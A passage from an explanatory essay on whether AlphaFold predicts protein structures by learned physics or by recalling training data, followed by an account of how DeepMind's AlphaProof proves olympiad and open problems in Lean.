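The TM-score measures how similar two structures are, from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means that they share a fold. It is needed here because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the decoy. If the two confidence scores, written as fractions, are 0.9 and 0.8, a decoy that AlphaFold leaves almost unchanged (TM-score 0.95) gets 0.68, while one that it largely rebuilds (TM-score 0.50) gets 0.36.

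The main test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method put the decoys in exactly the right order.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a neural network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

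Without an alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, even though it could rank good structures when given them.

All 133 proteins had known structures, and AlphaFold may have trained on many of them, so the decoys may have matched structures it had stored. But Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested it on proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, whose structures were not public when AlphaFold trained. For each protein, it ranked the 150 best models from automatic servers, and it did better than every ranking method entered in the contest. Recall of exact structures cannot explain this result, though some of the contest proteins may have resembled known ones.

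The researchers also used the score to search for structures. They linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to generate candidates and the other to score them. Without using any alignment, this search substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins. In other cases it got stuck on poor structures with low confidence.

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a score that is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape, not a literal thermodynamic quantity. A network could learn such a score from what well-packed proteins usually look like, without representing the forces between atoms.

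### Training without whole classes of fold

Removing structures from the training data is a more direct test of recall, but DeepMind did not release the code needed to retrain AlphaFold 2. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built OpenFold, a copy that others could train. It matched the original's accuracy, averaging 0.911 compared with AlphaFold 2's 0.913 on lDDT, the 0-to-1 score that pLDDT estimates.

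The copy reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, so the team could do many short runs on restricted data. Using less data reduced accuracy surprisingly little. A network trained on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, 7.6 per cent of the total, scored above 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full data. With only 1,000 chains the score was 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median in the 2018 contest, which used a different set of proteins.

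The team then removed whole kinds of shape from the training data. Proteins commonly contain α-helices, in which the chain coils, and β-sheets, in which stretches of chain lie side by side. The CATH catalogue sorts protein parts into four broad classes by how much of each element they contain, then into 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies, which describe the arrangement in increasing detail. The table gives scores for some of the restricted networks on the same set of nearly 200 ordinary proteins.

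| Training data | Average lDDT |
|---|---|
| All topologies except 100 | 0.806 |
| 10% of the remaining topologies | 0.678 |
| 5% of the remaining topologies | 0.567 |
| All architectures except five | 0.795 |
| 5% of the remaining architectures | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical proteins only | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheet proteins only | 0.713 |

The last two networks also scored above 0.7 on proteins that combine helices and sheets, although one of the two elements was almost absent from their training data. However, the network trained on helical proteins failed to form proper sheets in the human protein TMED1 and wrongly put a small helix in part of it. In a mostly helical rice protein, the same network predicted the path of the few sheet regions roughly correctly but placed their atoms too imprecisely for them to count as sheets.

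Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and depends less on having seen the whole fold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recalls complete structures. However, the two groups of proteins were not perfectly separated, since the "mostly helical" proteins contained some sheet and the "mostly sheet" proteins contained some helix.

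The result gives the physics hypothesis only limited support. All these networks received alignments, and earlier programs had inferred a good deal of structure from coevolution without training on any structures. Ahdritz and colleagues also report that networks trained this briefly do not acquire the energy function that Roney and Ovchinnikov found. A network can therefore become fairly accurate on unfamiliar folds before it learns to score structures without an alignment.

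### Weakening a trained network

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened the trained network rather than changing its training data. In the main setting, he reduced the parameters in some of the Evoformer's 48 blocks by a quarter and smoothed them slightly, starting from the first block, and then ran a prediction. He reasons that a damaged lookup table should produce a wrong entry or nonsense, whereas a network that had learned which contacts hold a protein together might lose them in a physically sensible order.

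He tried this on ubiquitin, a small protein whose stability biologists have studied for decades. With 4 to 20 blocks weakened, the prediction stayed within 0.85 ångströms of the laboratory structure. With 30 weakened, the average error was 3.9 ångströms and the predicted protein was unfolding. Mehta sorted the protein's contacts into three groups and varied the strength of the damage and the smoothing over 192 settings, 84 of which broke all three groups. In all 84, the group found to be least stable in experiments broke first. The core of the fold lasted longest in 67 and tied for longest in the other 17.

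Random changes of the same size broke the protein chain in 80 per cent of runs, often in dozens of places. Mehta's method broke it in 18 per cent, nearly always by stretching a single bond.

These results are suggestive, but ubiquitin is among the proteins with the most structures in the archive, and Mehta accepts that the network may have memorised its structure. He argues that memorised snapshots would not explain an ordered path between the folded and unfolded forms. But the path is a series of separate predictions from increasingly damaged networks, and it may reflect how firmly the parameters encode each contact, which could depend on how consistently that contact appears in related proteins. Mehta does not rule out that the network just fails gradually. He also used unusually small alignments, because larger ones hid the effect, and he tested the order of unfolding on only one protein.

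### Proteins with two shapes

Fold-switching proteins are a harder test because one sequence can take two quite different shapes. One example is KaiB, part of the internal clock of certain bacteria. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one of KaiB's shapes. Mehta looked for the other by weakening five separately trained versions of the network, but none of the 71,775 structures resembled it, and the predicted protein unfolded instead.

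Mehta probably goes too far in taking this as a limit on what the parameters encode. Other researchers had obtained both KaiB shapes from AlphaFold 2 with AF-cluster, a method that splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes a prediction from each. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) reproduced those predictions in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The network can therefore produce the second shape, even though weakening the parameters does not make it do so.

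Chakravarty and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health then tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins. Laboratories had determined both shapes of each protein, and AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on all of them. The team generated more than 280,000 predictions with several methods and counted a protein as a success if both of its shapes were matched by at least one prediction each. AF-cluster succeeded for 18 proteins, AlphaFold 2 with standard settings for 11 and AlphaFold 3 for 7. All the methods together succeeded for 32, or 35 per cent.

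Missing evidence does not fully explain the failures. An earlier analysis had found signs of coevolution for both shapes in the alignments of 56 of these proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one of the shapes in 35 of them.

The team also tested AlphaFold on seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data. Across about 280,000 further predictions, it got the second shape right for one of the seven.

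Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH, a protein that helps control which genes the bacterium *E. coli* expresses. One end of RfaH is a bundle of helices when the protein is inactive and refolds into a sheet when the protein becomes active. The archive contains both forms of the *E. coli* protein, and AlphaFold predicts both. Among the five relatives, AlphaFold predicted the helical form with moderate confidence only for the one whose switching region is most like that of the *E. coli* protein. AF-cluster produced helices for four of the five, but with low confidence, and also for two other relatives that experiments suggest do not switch.

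The sixth protein, Sa1, is engineered to change shape with temperature, and AlphaFold found only one of its two folds. The seventh, BCCIPα, is a human protein. Its sequence is 80 per cent identical to that of another human protein, BCCIPβ, but its known structure is completely different. More than half of the predictions for BCCIPα had the shape of BCCIPβ.

One correct answer in seven is a poor result, but the sample is small and five of the proteins belong to one family. BCCIPα may not switch folds. Its structure was determined while it was attached to another protein, so on its own it might take the shape that AlphaFold predicted. A newer sampling method has found the missing shape of Sa1, although Chakravarty and colleagues point out that a related protein with that shape was probably in the training data.

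### Evidence for recall in RfaH

To look for memorised shapes, the team gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of the end of RfaH that switches shape, with no alignment, and ran the network once, without recycling. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices. In the laboratory, this piece folds into a sheet when it is separated from the rest of the protein. The training data probably contained the helical form as part of the whole protein, so the network seems to have recalled that shape even though it was wrong for the isolated piece.

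Another possible explanation is that the network predicted a helix from the local sequence, without any memory of RfaH. The OpenFold runs suggest that such networks learn which short stretches of sequence tend to form helices. The prediction would still be physically wrong, since the energy function should favour the sheet once the rest of the protein is gone.

A second experiment used the whole protein with its alignment. On the first pass, AlphaFold predicted a sheet, in line with the coevolution evidence, but with recycling that end of the protein became increasingly helical. The team repeated the first pass with each of the alignments used during recycling and got a sheet every time, so the change did not come from the alignment. They attribute it to memory. But the helical form is more stable in the complete, unbound protein, so a network that started from the structure implied by the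 alignment and moved towards lower energy, as Roney and Ovchinnikov propose, would also shift from sheet to helix. The experiment on the separate piece is therefore better evidence for recall.

A cleaner test is to withhold the second shapes from training, as researchers did with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, CFold still correctly predicted more than half of the withheld shapes it was tested on, which is far too many for recall alone. Most of these involved less drastic changes of shape. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* reports that CFold did much worse on fold switchers.

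### Can AlphaFold tell which shape is more stable?

Chakravarty and colleagues also applied the ranking procedure of Roney and Ovchinnikov to fold switchers. For each of 76 proteins, they gave AlphaFold 2 both of its real shapes as decoys and checked which one scored higher. The more stable shape scored higher half the time, no better than chance.

The usual confidence scores were also misleading. About 30 per cent of all the structures that AF-cluster generated for the 92 proteins matched neither known shape, but among those with the highest confidence scores, the share was nearly 70 per cent.

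The team concludes that AlphaFold 2 and 3 have "little–if any–knowledge of protein thermodynamics". That follows if such knowledge means knowing how much time a protein spends in each shape. It does not contradict the earlier ranking result, which required only that a correct structure score better than flawed ones. In the fold-switching test, both candidates were correct structures, and they could differ little in stability.

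### Altering the binding site

AlphaFold 3's predictions of where small molecules attach to proteins give another way to test its physics. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the molecule should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven of its residues have side chains close to the ATP, and the researchers replaced them in three ways:

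- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, oily groups
- with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position in the original enzyme. After each change to the enzyme, AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP in or near the old pocket. Several of the four programs' predictions contained overlapping atoms.

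The researchers then made the same three changes to 285 protein complexes. Whichever change they made, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

The researchers had no laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, so they used simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound to CDK2. It stayed bound to the original enzyme 61 per cent of the time and to the glycine version 42 per cent of the time, but never to the two versions with crowded pockets. AlphaFold 3's prediction that ATP would stay in place was therefore reasonable for the glycine version, and the case against AlphaFold 3 rests on the other two.

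Changes to the small molecule had more effect. As the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which made it bulkier and weakened its bonds to the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. When they changed ATP's charge from −3 to +3, AlphaFold 3 moved only part of the molecule. So AlphaFold 3 responds to some of the relevant chemistry, but too weakly.

Masters and colleagues offer an explanation that partly defends AlphaFold 3. Changing a few residues probably does not change the results of the search for related sequences and structures, so nearly all the evidence the program receives still describes a protein with a working pocket. The test is also far from anything in the training data, because no natural family of proteins has its whole binding site replaced at once. But a program that applied even basic physics to its final answer would not leave atoms overlapping.

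It is less clear that the program was recalling particular complexes. AlphaFold 3 made the same mistake on a structure of the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, even though that structure was not in its training data. Across the larger set, Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of similar training examples and how little the changes affected a prediction. The program may have learned a general tendency to place molecules in pockets of a recognisable kind.

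A broader benchmark gives stronger evidence that these programs depend on their training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that, by every measure of success it used, they predicted complexes of proteins and small molecules more accurately when the complexes were more similar to the training data.

Predictions can still be useful for finding drugs even when the program's physics is poor. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new molecules that bind to proteins whose structures became available only after AlphaFold 2's training. Searches using AlphaFold 2's models found about as many molecules, of about the same quality, as searches using laboratory structures. AlphaFold supplied only the protein's shape, and separate docking software scored how well each molecule fit.

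### How a rough energy function and recall can coexist

The two groups of results are consistent if AlphaFold learned a real but coarse energy function. Suppose its scores are typically off by 5 arbitrary units. A badly folded decoy might score 40 units worse than the true structure, so the network would almost always rank the two correctly. The two natural shapes of a fold switcher might differ by only 2 units, so the errors would make the choice between them close to random.

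AlphaFold was trained to match the structures in the archive. It never had to estimate how stable a structure was or how often the protein took another shape. The network could reduce its training error by learning what physically sound structures have in common or by memorising details of protein families that appear often. The training procedure does not favour either, so a large network can do both.

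Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that the sequence alignment brings AlphaFold close to a good structure, which the later stages then refine. For a familiar sequence, a stored association could also provide that starting point. Refinement would then improve the details of the remembered shape, but might never reach a very different one that would have scored just as well. This would explain why changing the alignment, as AF-cluster does, sometimes produces a second fold.

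This account is still a hypothesis, because nobody has identified one part of the network that stores shapes and another that scores them. It also applies mainly to AlphaFold 2. Roney and Ovchinnikov did not test AlphaFold 3, which has a different final stage, so the binding-site results do not show whether AlphaFold 3 uses the energy function they described.

### AlphaFold on the four-step scale

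When a protein or a close relative of it was in the training data, AlphaFold's prediction is retrieval or close to it. The program may adjust the known structure to fit the new sequence, and those adjustments can matter a great deal to a biologist, but the overall shape was already in the data.

AlphaFold correctly predicts the structure of an unfamiliar protein with many known relatives by recombining local patterns and evidence from the sequence alignment. The OpenFold runs show that such a network can build folds missing from its training data this way. When an unfamiliar protein has few relatives, or switches between folds, AlphaFold often has no correct candidate structure to score.

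The learned energy function is the strongest candidate for a higher step, since it ranked decoys better than one that experts designed by hand. But researchers were already looking for a better energy function, so it is not a new concept in the sense used here. It is also not a departure from human practice, because DeepAccNet shows that researchers had not dismissed the idea of learning one from data.

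It is not always obvious beforehand which proteins count as familiar. BCCIPα has a very familiar sequence, and its resemblance to known proteins probably led AlphaFold to predict the wrong structure.

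## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems in Lean

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, whereas checking one of AlphaFold's predictions takes laboratory work. DeepMind's program AlphaProof learns from that computer check much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though it took days rather than the hours allowed to contestants.

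### A small proof, and what the check guarantees

In Lean, the statement still to be proved is called the goal, and the user changes it step by step with commands called tactics. The *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), uses a simple theorem as an example: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, this is written P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. The proof below spells out each step.

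| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| intro h | Assumes that P and Q are both true, and names this assumption h | Q ∧ P |
| constructor | Splits the goal in two | Q and, separately, P |
| exact h.2 | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| exact h.1 | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

Other tactics do many steps at once, and Hubert and colleagues need only two for the whole proof. In either case the tactics build a proof term, a complete record of the argument. Here the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A core part of Lean, the kernel, then checks the term. A faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the term it built.

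If the kernel has no bugs, a successful check guarantees that the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the axioms. A single false axiom can make every statement provable, so AlphaProof's final check confirms that each proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. DeepMind's team corrected miniF2F, a widely used set of school contest problems in Lean, because some of its problems were false as written and others had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions make a problem trivial. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

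Problems that ask for an answer have a further loophole. If a problem asks for all the numbers with some property, a program could reply "the numbers with that property", and Lean would accept this as correct. *The formal-imo benchmark*, DeepMind's collection of past olympiad problems, labels the answer in each such problem, which makes it easy for a person to inspect.

A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding it. The check is still valuable because language models write convincing proofs that may be wrong. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician writes that their arguments are mostly correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge".

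### A million problems become 80 million statements

AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a new problem for each proof. People had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and for about 50 of them they also wrote out their reasoning. Gemini produced similar reasoning for the rest. The translator then made repeated attempts at problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the expert's version. Each translation it proved equivalent became a new training example, and the examples eventually numbered about 70,000.

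The finished translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, it translated correctly on the first attempt 60 per cent of the time. The rate was 81 per cent in algebra but only 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

These errors did little harm, because a bad translation is still a mathematical statement. For example, if "the square of every odd number is odd" is mistranslated as "the square of every number is odd", AlphaProof can disprove it with the number 2 and learn from the disproof. During training, each statement came with a random instruction to prove or disprove it.

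The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's specialised chips). The main reinforcement learning took another 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes in the current goals and assumptions as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Like the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it first learned from human examples. It trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib.

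The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for every tactic until the proof was complete. A position that needs five more tactics is thus worth −5. When a tactic splits a goal, the value is that of the longer branch. Splitting a ten-step proof into two branches of five is therefore worth more than splitting it into one and nine, which encourages the program to divide problems evenly.

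The search again follows the option with the highest Q + U. If n is the estimated number of tactics left, including the one under consideration, then

Q = 0.99<sup>n − 1</sup>.

A tactic that finishes the proof scores 1, one with five steps left scores 0.96, and one with 50 left scores 0.61. If a goal has split in two, the search favours the part that looks harder, because both parts must be proved. Unlike a Go program, which must commit to a move when its turn ends, AlphaProof can return to any earlier point in the proof.

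AlphaProof also uses prior probabilities differently from AlphaGo. In the AlphaGo example, a low prior kept a move out of the search for about 50,000 tries. AlphaProof raises each prior to the power of 1/200, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.0001 into 0.955, so all the tactics under consideration start out nearly equal. But the search can consider only tactics that the network has proposed, and according to Hubert and colleagues, the network proposes six at a time. A tactic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.06 per cent chance of being among the first six. With the published settings, the network proposes a second batch only after the search has visited the position about 2,150 times.

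AlphaProof is therefore less likely than AlphaGo to reach one very improbable step just by searching longer. It can still find an unusual proof by combining many ordinary steps, and further training can make an improbable step more likely.

The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. A scheduling program favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed a longer search after each failure. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

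### Practising on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, yielding hundreds of thousands for a single problem. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on this set. Hubert and colleagues compare the method to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to try a related problem when stuck.

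The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved on three tests. The miniF2F problems come from school contests, and formal-imo contains 258 past olympiad problems, none of them in geometry. The third test has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
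| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because DeepMind used its own corrected version of the test. The results in the last row took a thousand times as much computing as those at 12 TPU-hours, and were about 15 percentage points higher on the two harder tests. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 76 per cent of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73 per cent in algebra, but only 20 per cent in combinatorics.

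DeepMind kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data. However, the general web text may have included solutions in ordinary language. AlphaProof could therefore have learned the idea behind an old problem, so a new olympiad was a better test.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Each problem was worth seven points.

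| Problem | Subject | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither program |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither program |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, judged the four solutions and gave them all full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), that was at the top of the silver-medal range. Gold began at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

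AlphaGeometry 2 is a separate system that does not use Lean. Its language model suggests extra points to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program works out what follows. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 in 19 seconds. AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its three problems, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. In the discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more with three days.

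People also helped by translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges did not object, since they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems, and contestants also receive them in their own languages. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator translated problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly, so AlphaProof might have solved the same three without this help.

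Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to problem 6.

Problem 5 was hard even to state in Lean, and the experts failed to do so on the first day. A snail must cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, in which every row except the first and last hides one monster, with no two in the same column. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start. The smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing is, surprisingly, three. *alphaproof and the imo*, a detailed analysis of the results, points out that the idea of a strategy is natural to people but awkward to define formally. The translator's low success rate in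 combinatorics probably added to the difficulty, because AlphaProof would have had fewer sound problems of this kind to practise on.

### Problem 6

Problem 6 concerns functions that turn each rational number (a whole number or fraction) into another. For every pair x and y, at least one of two equations must hold. The first is

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y,

and the second is the same with x and y swapped:

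f(y + f(x)) = f(y) + x.

For any such function, one can count the different values that f(r) + f(−r) takes as r varies. The task is to find the largest possible count and prove it. The answer is 2, so a full solution needs an example with two values and a proof that no such function has more.

Obvious examples, such as f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, always give a total of 0. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the example that people seem to have found most often:

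f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. This function keeps the whole part of a number and subtracts the fractional part instead of adding it. It turns 1.3, which is 1 + 0.3, into 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. It turns −1.3, which is −2 + 0.7, into −2 − 0.7, or −2.7. The total is −2, as it is for every number that isn't whole, while whole numbers give 0. Rounding up instead of down also works, with totals of 0 and 2.

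To see that the function meets the condition, let x = n + t and y = m + s, where n and m are the whole parts and t and s are the fractional parts. Then x + f(y) = n + m + (t − s). If t is at least s, this number has whole part n + m and fractional part t − s, so f(x + f(y)) = n + m − t + s. That equals f(x) + y, so the first equation holds. If t is smaller than s, the same argument with x and y swapped gives the second equation.

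Chen's proof that there are never more than two totals is short:

1. Two different numbers cannot have the same value of f. Suppose f(a) = f(b). One of the equations must hold for a and b, say f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Setting x and y both equal to a gives f(a + f(a)) = f(a) + a. The left sides are equal, so a = b.
2. Write T(r) for f(r) + f(−r), and suppose that f(s + f(r)) = f(s) + r. Setting x = s + f(r) and y = −r in the original condition leaves two possibilities. Either f(s + T(r)) = f(s), and then T(r) = 0 by step 1, or f(f(s)) = s + T(r).
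3. Suppose T(a) and T(b) are both different from 0. One of the equations must hold for a and b, say f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Step 2 then gives f(f(a)) = a + T(b). It also gives f(f(a)) = a + T(a), because the condition always holds when x and y are both a. So T(a) = T(b), and 0 is the only other total possible.

Only five contestants solved the problem completely. Finding the example was probably one obstacle. Someone who tries only straight-line formulas will find only the total 0, and may conclude that the answer is 1. The function above jumps at every whole number, and nothing in the question mentions rounding. Etienne (2024), in *Anatomy of an FE*, reaches the function by first proving facts about the totals, and thinks that without them the fractional part seems to come "out of thin air". Chen found another example, ⌊2x⌋ − x, by looking at the possible values of x + f(x). These are all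 the rational numbers for f(x) = x and only 0 for f(x) = −x, so he looked for a function that would make them the whole numbers.

Time was probably another obstacle. *alphaproof and the imo* describes the problem as more deep than tricky, since a solver must build up many intermediate results. It also suggests that some contestants left the page blank because the last problem has a reputation for being nearly impossible.

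Any sensible list of candidates would include the number 2, so AlphaProof did not have to discover it. But the wrong candidates were hard to eliminate. AlphaProof needed an unusual function like the one above to rule out 1, and to rule out a number above 2 it had to prove that some smaller limit always holds, which is much of the original problem. This probably explains why it eliminated so few wrong answers in the first ten minutes.

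According to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof's proof looks nothing like the known human solutions. It applies the condition repeatedly, splits the problem into a very large number of cases, and deals with each in turn. It establishes no general facts about f, such as the one in step 1 above.

### What mathematicians thought of the proofs

DeepMind's announcement quotes Gowers as saying that the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. He may well have meant the function in problem 6, though the announcement does not identify the construction. *alphaproof and the imo*, by contrast, found no sign of interesting mathematics in the rest of the solution to problem 6. These judgements are compatible, because finding the example and proving the limit are separate tasks. A proof made up of so many cases also gives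 a reader little idea why the limit is 2.

Lean experts in the discussion that Wieser opened admired the achievement and were amused by the code. Floris van Doorn called the proofs "incredibly ugly". The solution to problem 2 starts with a pointless induction on the number 12, then solves the whole problem inside the first case. DeepMind's experts added the explanatory comments themselves. AlphaProof was not rewarded for writing clearly. Its reward favoured proofs with fewer tactics, but a long, unreadable tactic counted the same as a short one.

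Some of its proofs are compact. For an inequality from the 2020 olympiad, AlphaProof applied a standard result about averages from Mathlib, then gave the remaining algebra to an automatic tactic with a few hints. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that AlphaProof sometimes finds proofs that differ from the known human ones and may be more concise. Problem 6 is evidence that its proofs can differ, but not that they can be more concise.

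Mathematicians also disagreed about what the result meant for research. Gowers told the New York Times that "a useful research tool can't be all that far away". Buzzard was more doubtful, because olympiad problems can be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, whereas the interesting conjectures in his field could not yet be stated in Lean. Kim Morrison thought an incomprehensible prover could still be useful, because mathematicians often want to know whether a minor statement is true before building on it, and a plain "yes" would help.

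Alongside the paper, *Nature* published a commentary, *Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test* (listed with the press release in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The mathematician Marta Macho-Stadler told Science Media Centre Spain that she expected such systems to become faster and solve more kinds of problems, but thought that some complex problems need more than training.

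AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 is recombination on the four-step scale. Its key idea is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, where a and b are the numbers in the question. Chen traces this technique to a 2005 olympiad problem and knows of no solution that avoids it. AlphaProof's proof also closely matches one of the official solutions.

AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 is a stronger example of a departure from human practice, since people could in principle work through all the cases but look for general facts instead. Its success does not show that they are wrong to do so, whereas later analysis of move 37 did show that professionals had misjudged the high shoulder hit. The human proof is shorter and explains more. The kind of function AlphaProof needed was not new either, since any full solution required one and five contestants had solved the problem in full. Hubert and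 colleagues do not claim any new concepts. They note that olympiad problems draw on a fixed library of ideas, and that research would require adding to it.

### Olympiads after 2024

The silver-medal result was the best by a machine for one year. At the 2025 olympiad, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard, as The Star's *Google AI system wins gold medal in International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reported. The system, a version of Gemini, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and Google said it had kept to the contestants' time limit, according to SpaceDaily. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result. The organisers cautioned that they could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

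Lean-based systems reached the same level that year. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that first reasons in ordinary language, breaks the problem into intermediate results, and then searches for Lean proofs of them. AlphaProof had instead searched directly in Lean.

By 2026 olympiad problems no longer seriously challenged the best systems, and attention had shifted to research mathematics. Castelvecchi reported in May that many recent advances in it had come from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training.

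## Lean-checked answers to open problems, and whether they were new

Whoever sets an olympiad problem already has a solution, so a program that solves it does not answer an open question. A Lean proof that solves a problem listed as open is new mathematics, unless someone had already solved the problem and the people who listed it missed the solution.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reported the first large test of this kind. The system, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, combines a Gemini language model with AlphaProof. It settled 9 of 353 statements based on Paul Erdős's open problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number sequences.

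The Erdős problems come from a website that lists more than 1,200 and is run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. The team attempted every statement that volunteers had put into Lean by early February 2026, so it could not pick the easy ones, though the set favours problems that are easy to state in Lean. For the OEIS, Gemini chose 500 of 2,649 conjectures as good candidates for automatic proof and left out famous ones. This selection may partly explain why the success rate was 9 per cent on the OEIS conjectures and under 3 per cent on the Erdős statements.

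### How the agent works

The agent works on proof sketches, which are Lean files containing the theorem and an argument for it, with the word "sorry" marking each gap.

1. The program picks a sketch from its collection and gives it to Gemini with notes on earlier attempts.
2. Gemini edits the sketch up to 90 times, and Lean reports any errors after each edit.
3. AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps with a short tree search. It reports each gap as proved, disproved or unresolved, and a disproof warns Gemini that its plan relies on a false claim.
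4. The program adds the new sketch to the collection if it compiles and the theorem is unchanged.
5. A faster Gemini model ranks sketches in groups of seven, and the program turns the rankings into Elo ratings. The model's instructions favour sketches with only routine gaps over sketches that leave out the central idea.

Ten copies of Gemini work in parallel until one sketch has no gaps left and passes a final check like AlphaProof's.

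The program chooses a sketch in step 1 with a rule much like the one in AlphaGo's search:

score = q + 0.2√T / (1 + v).

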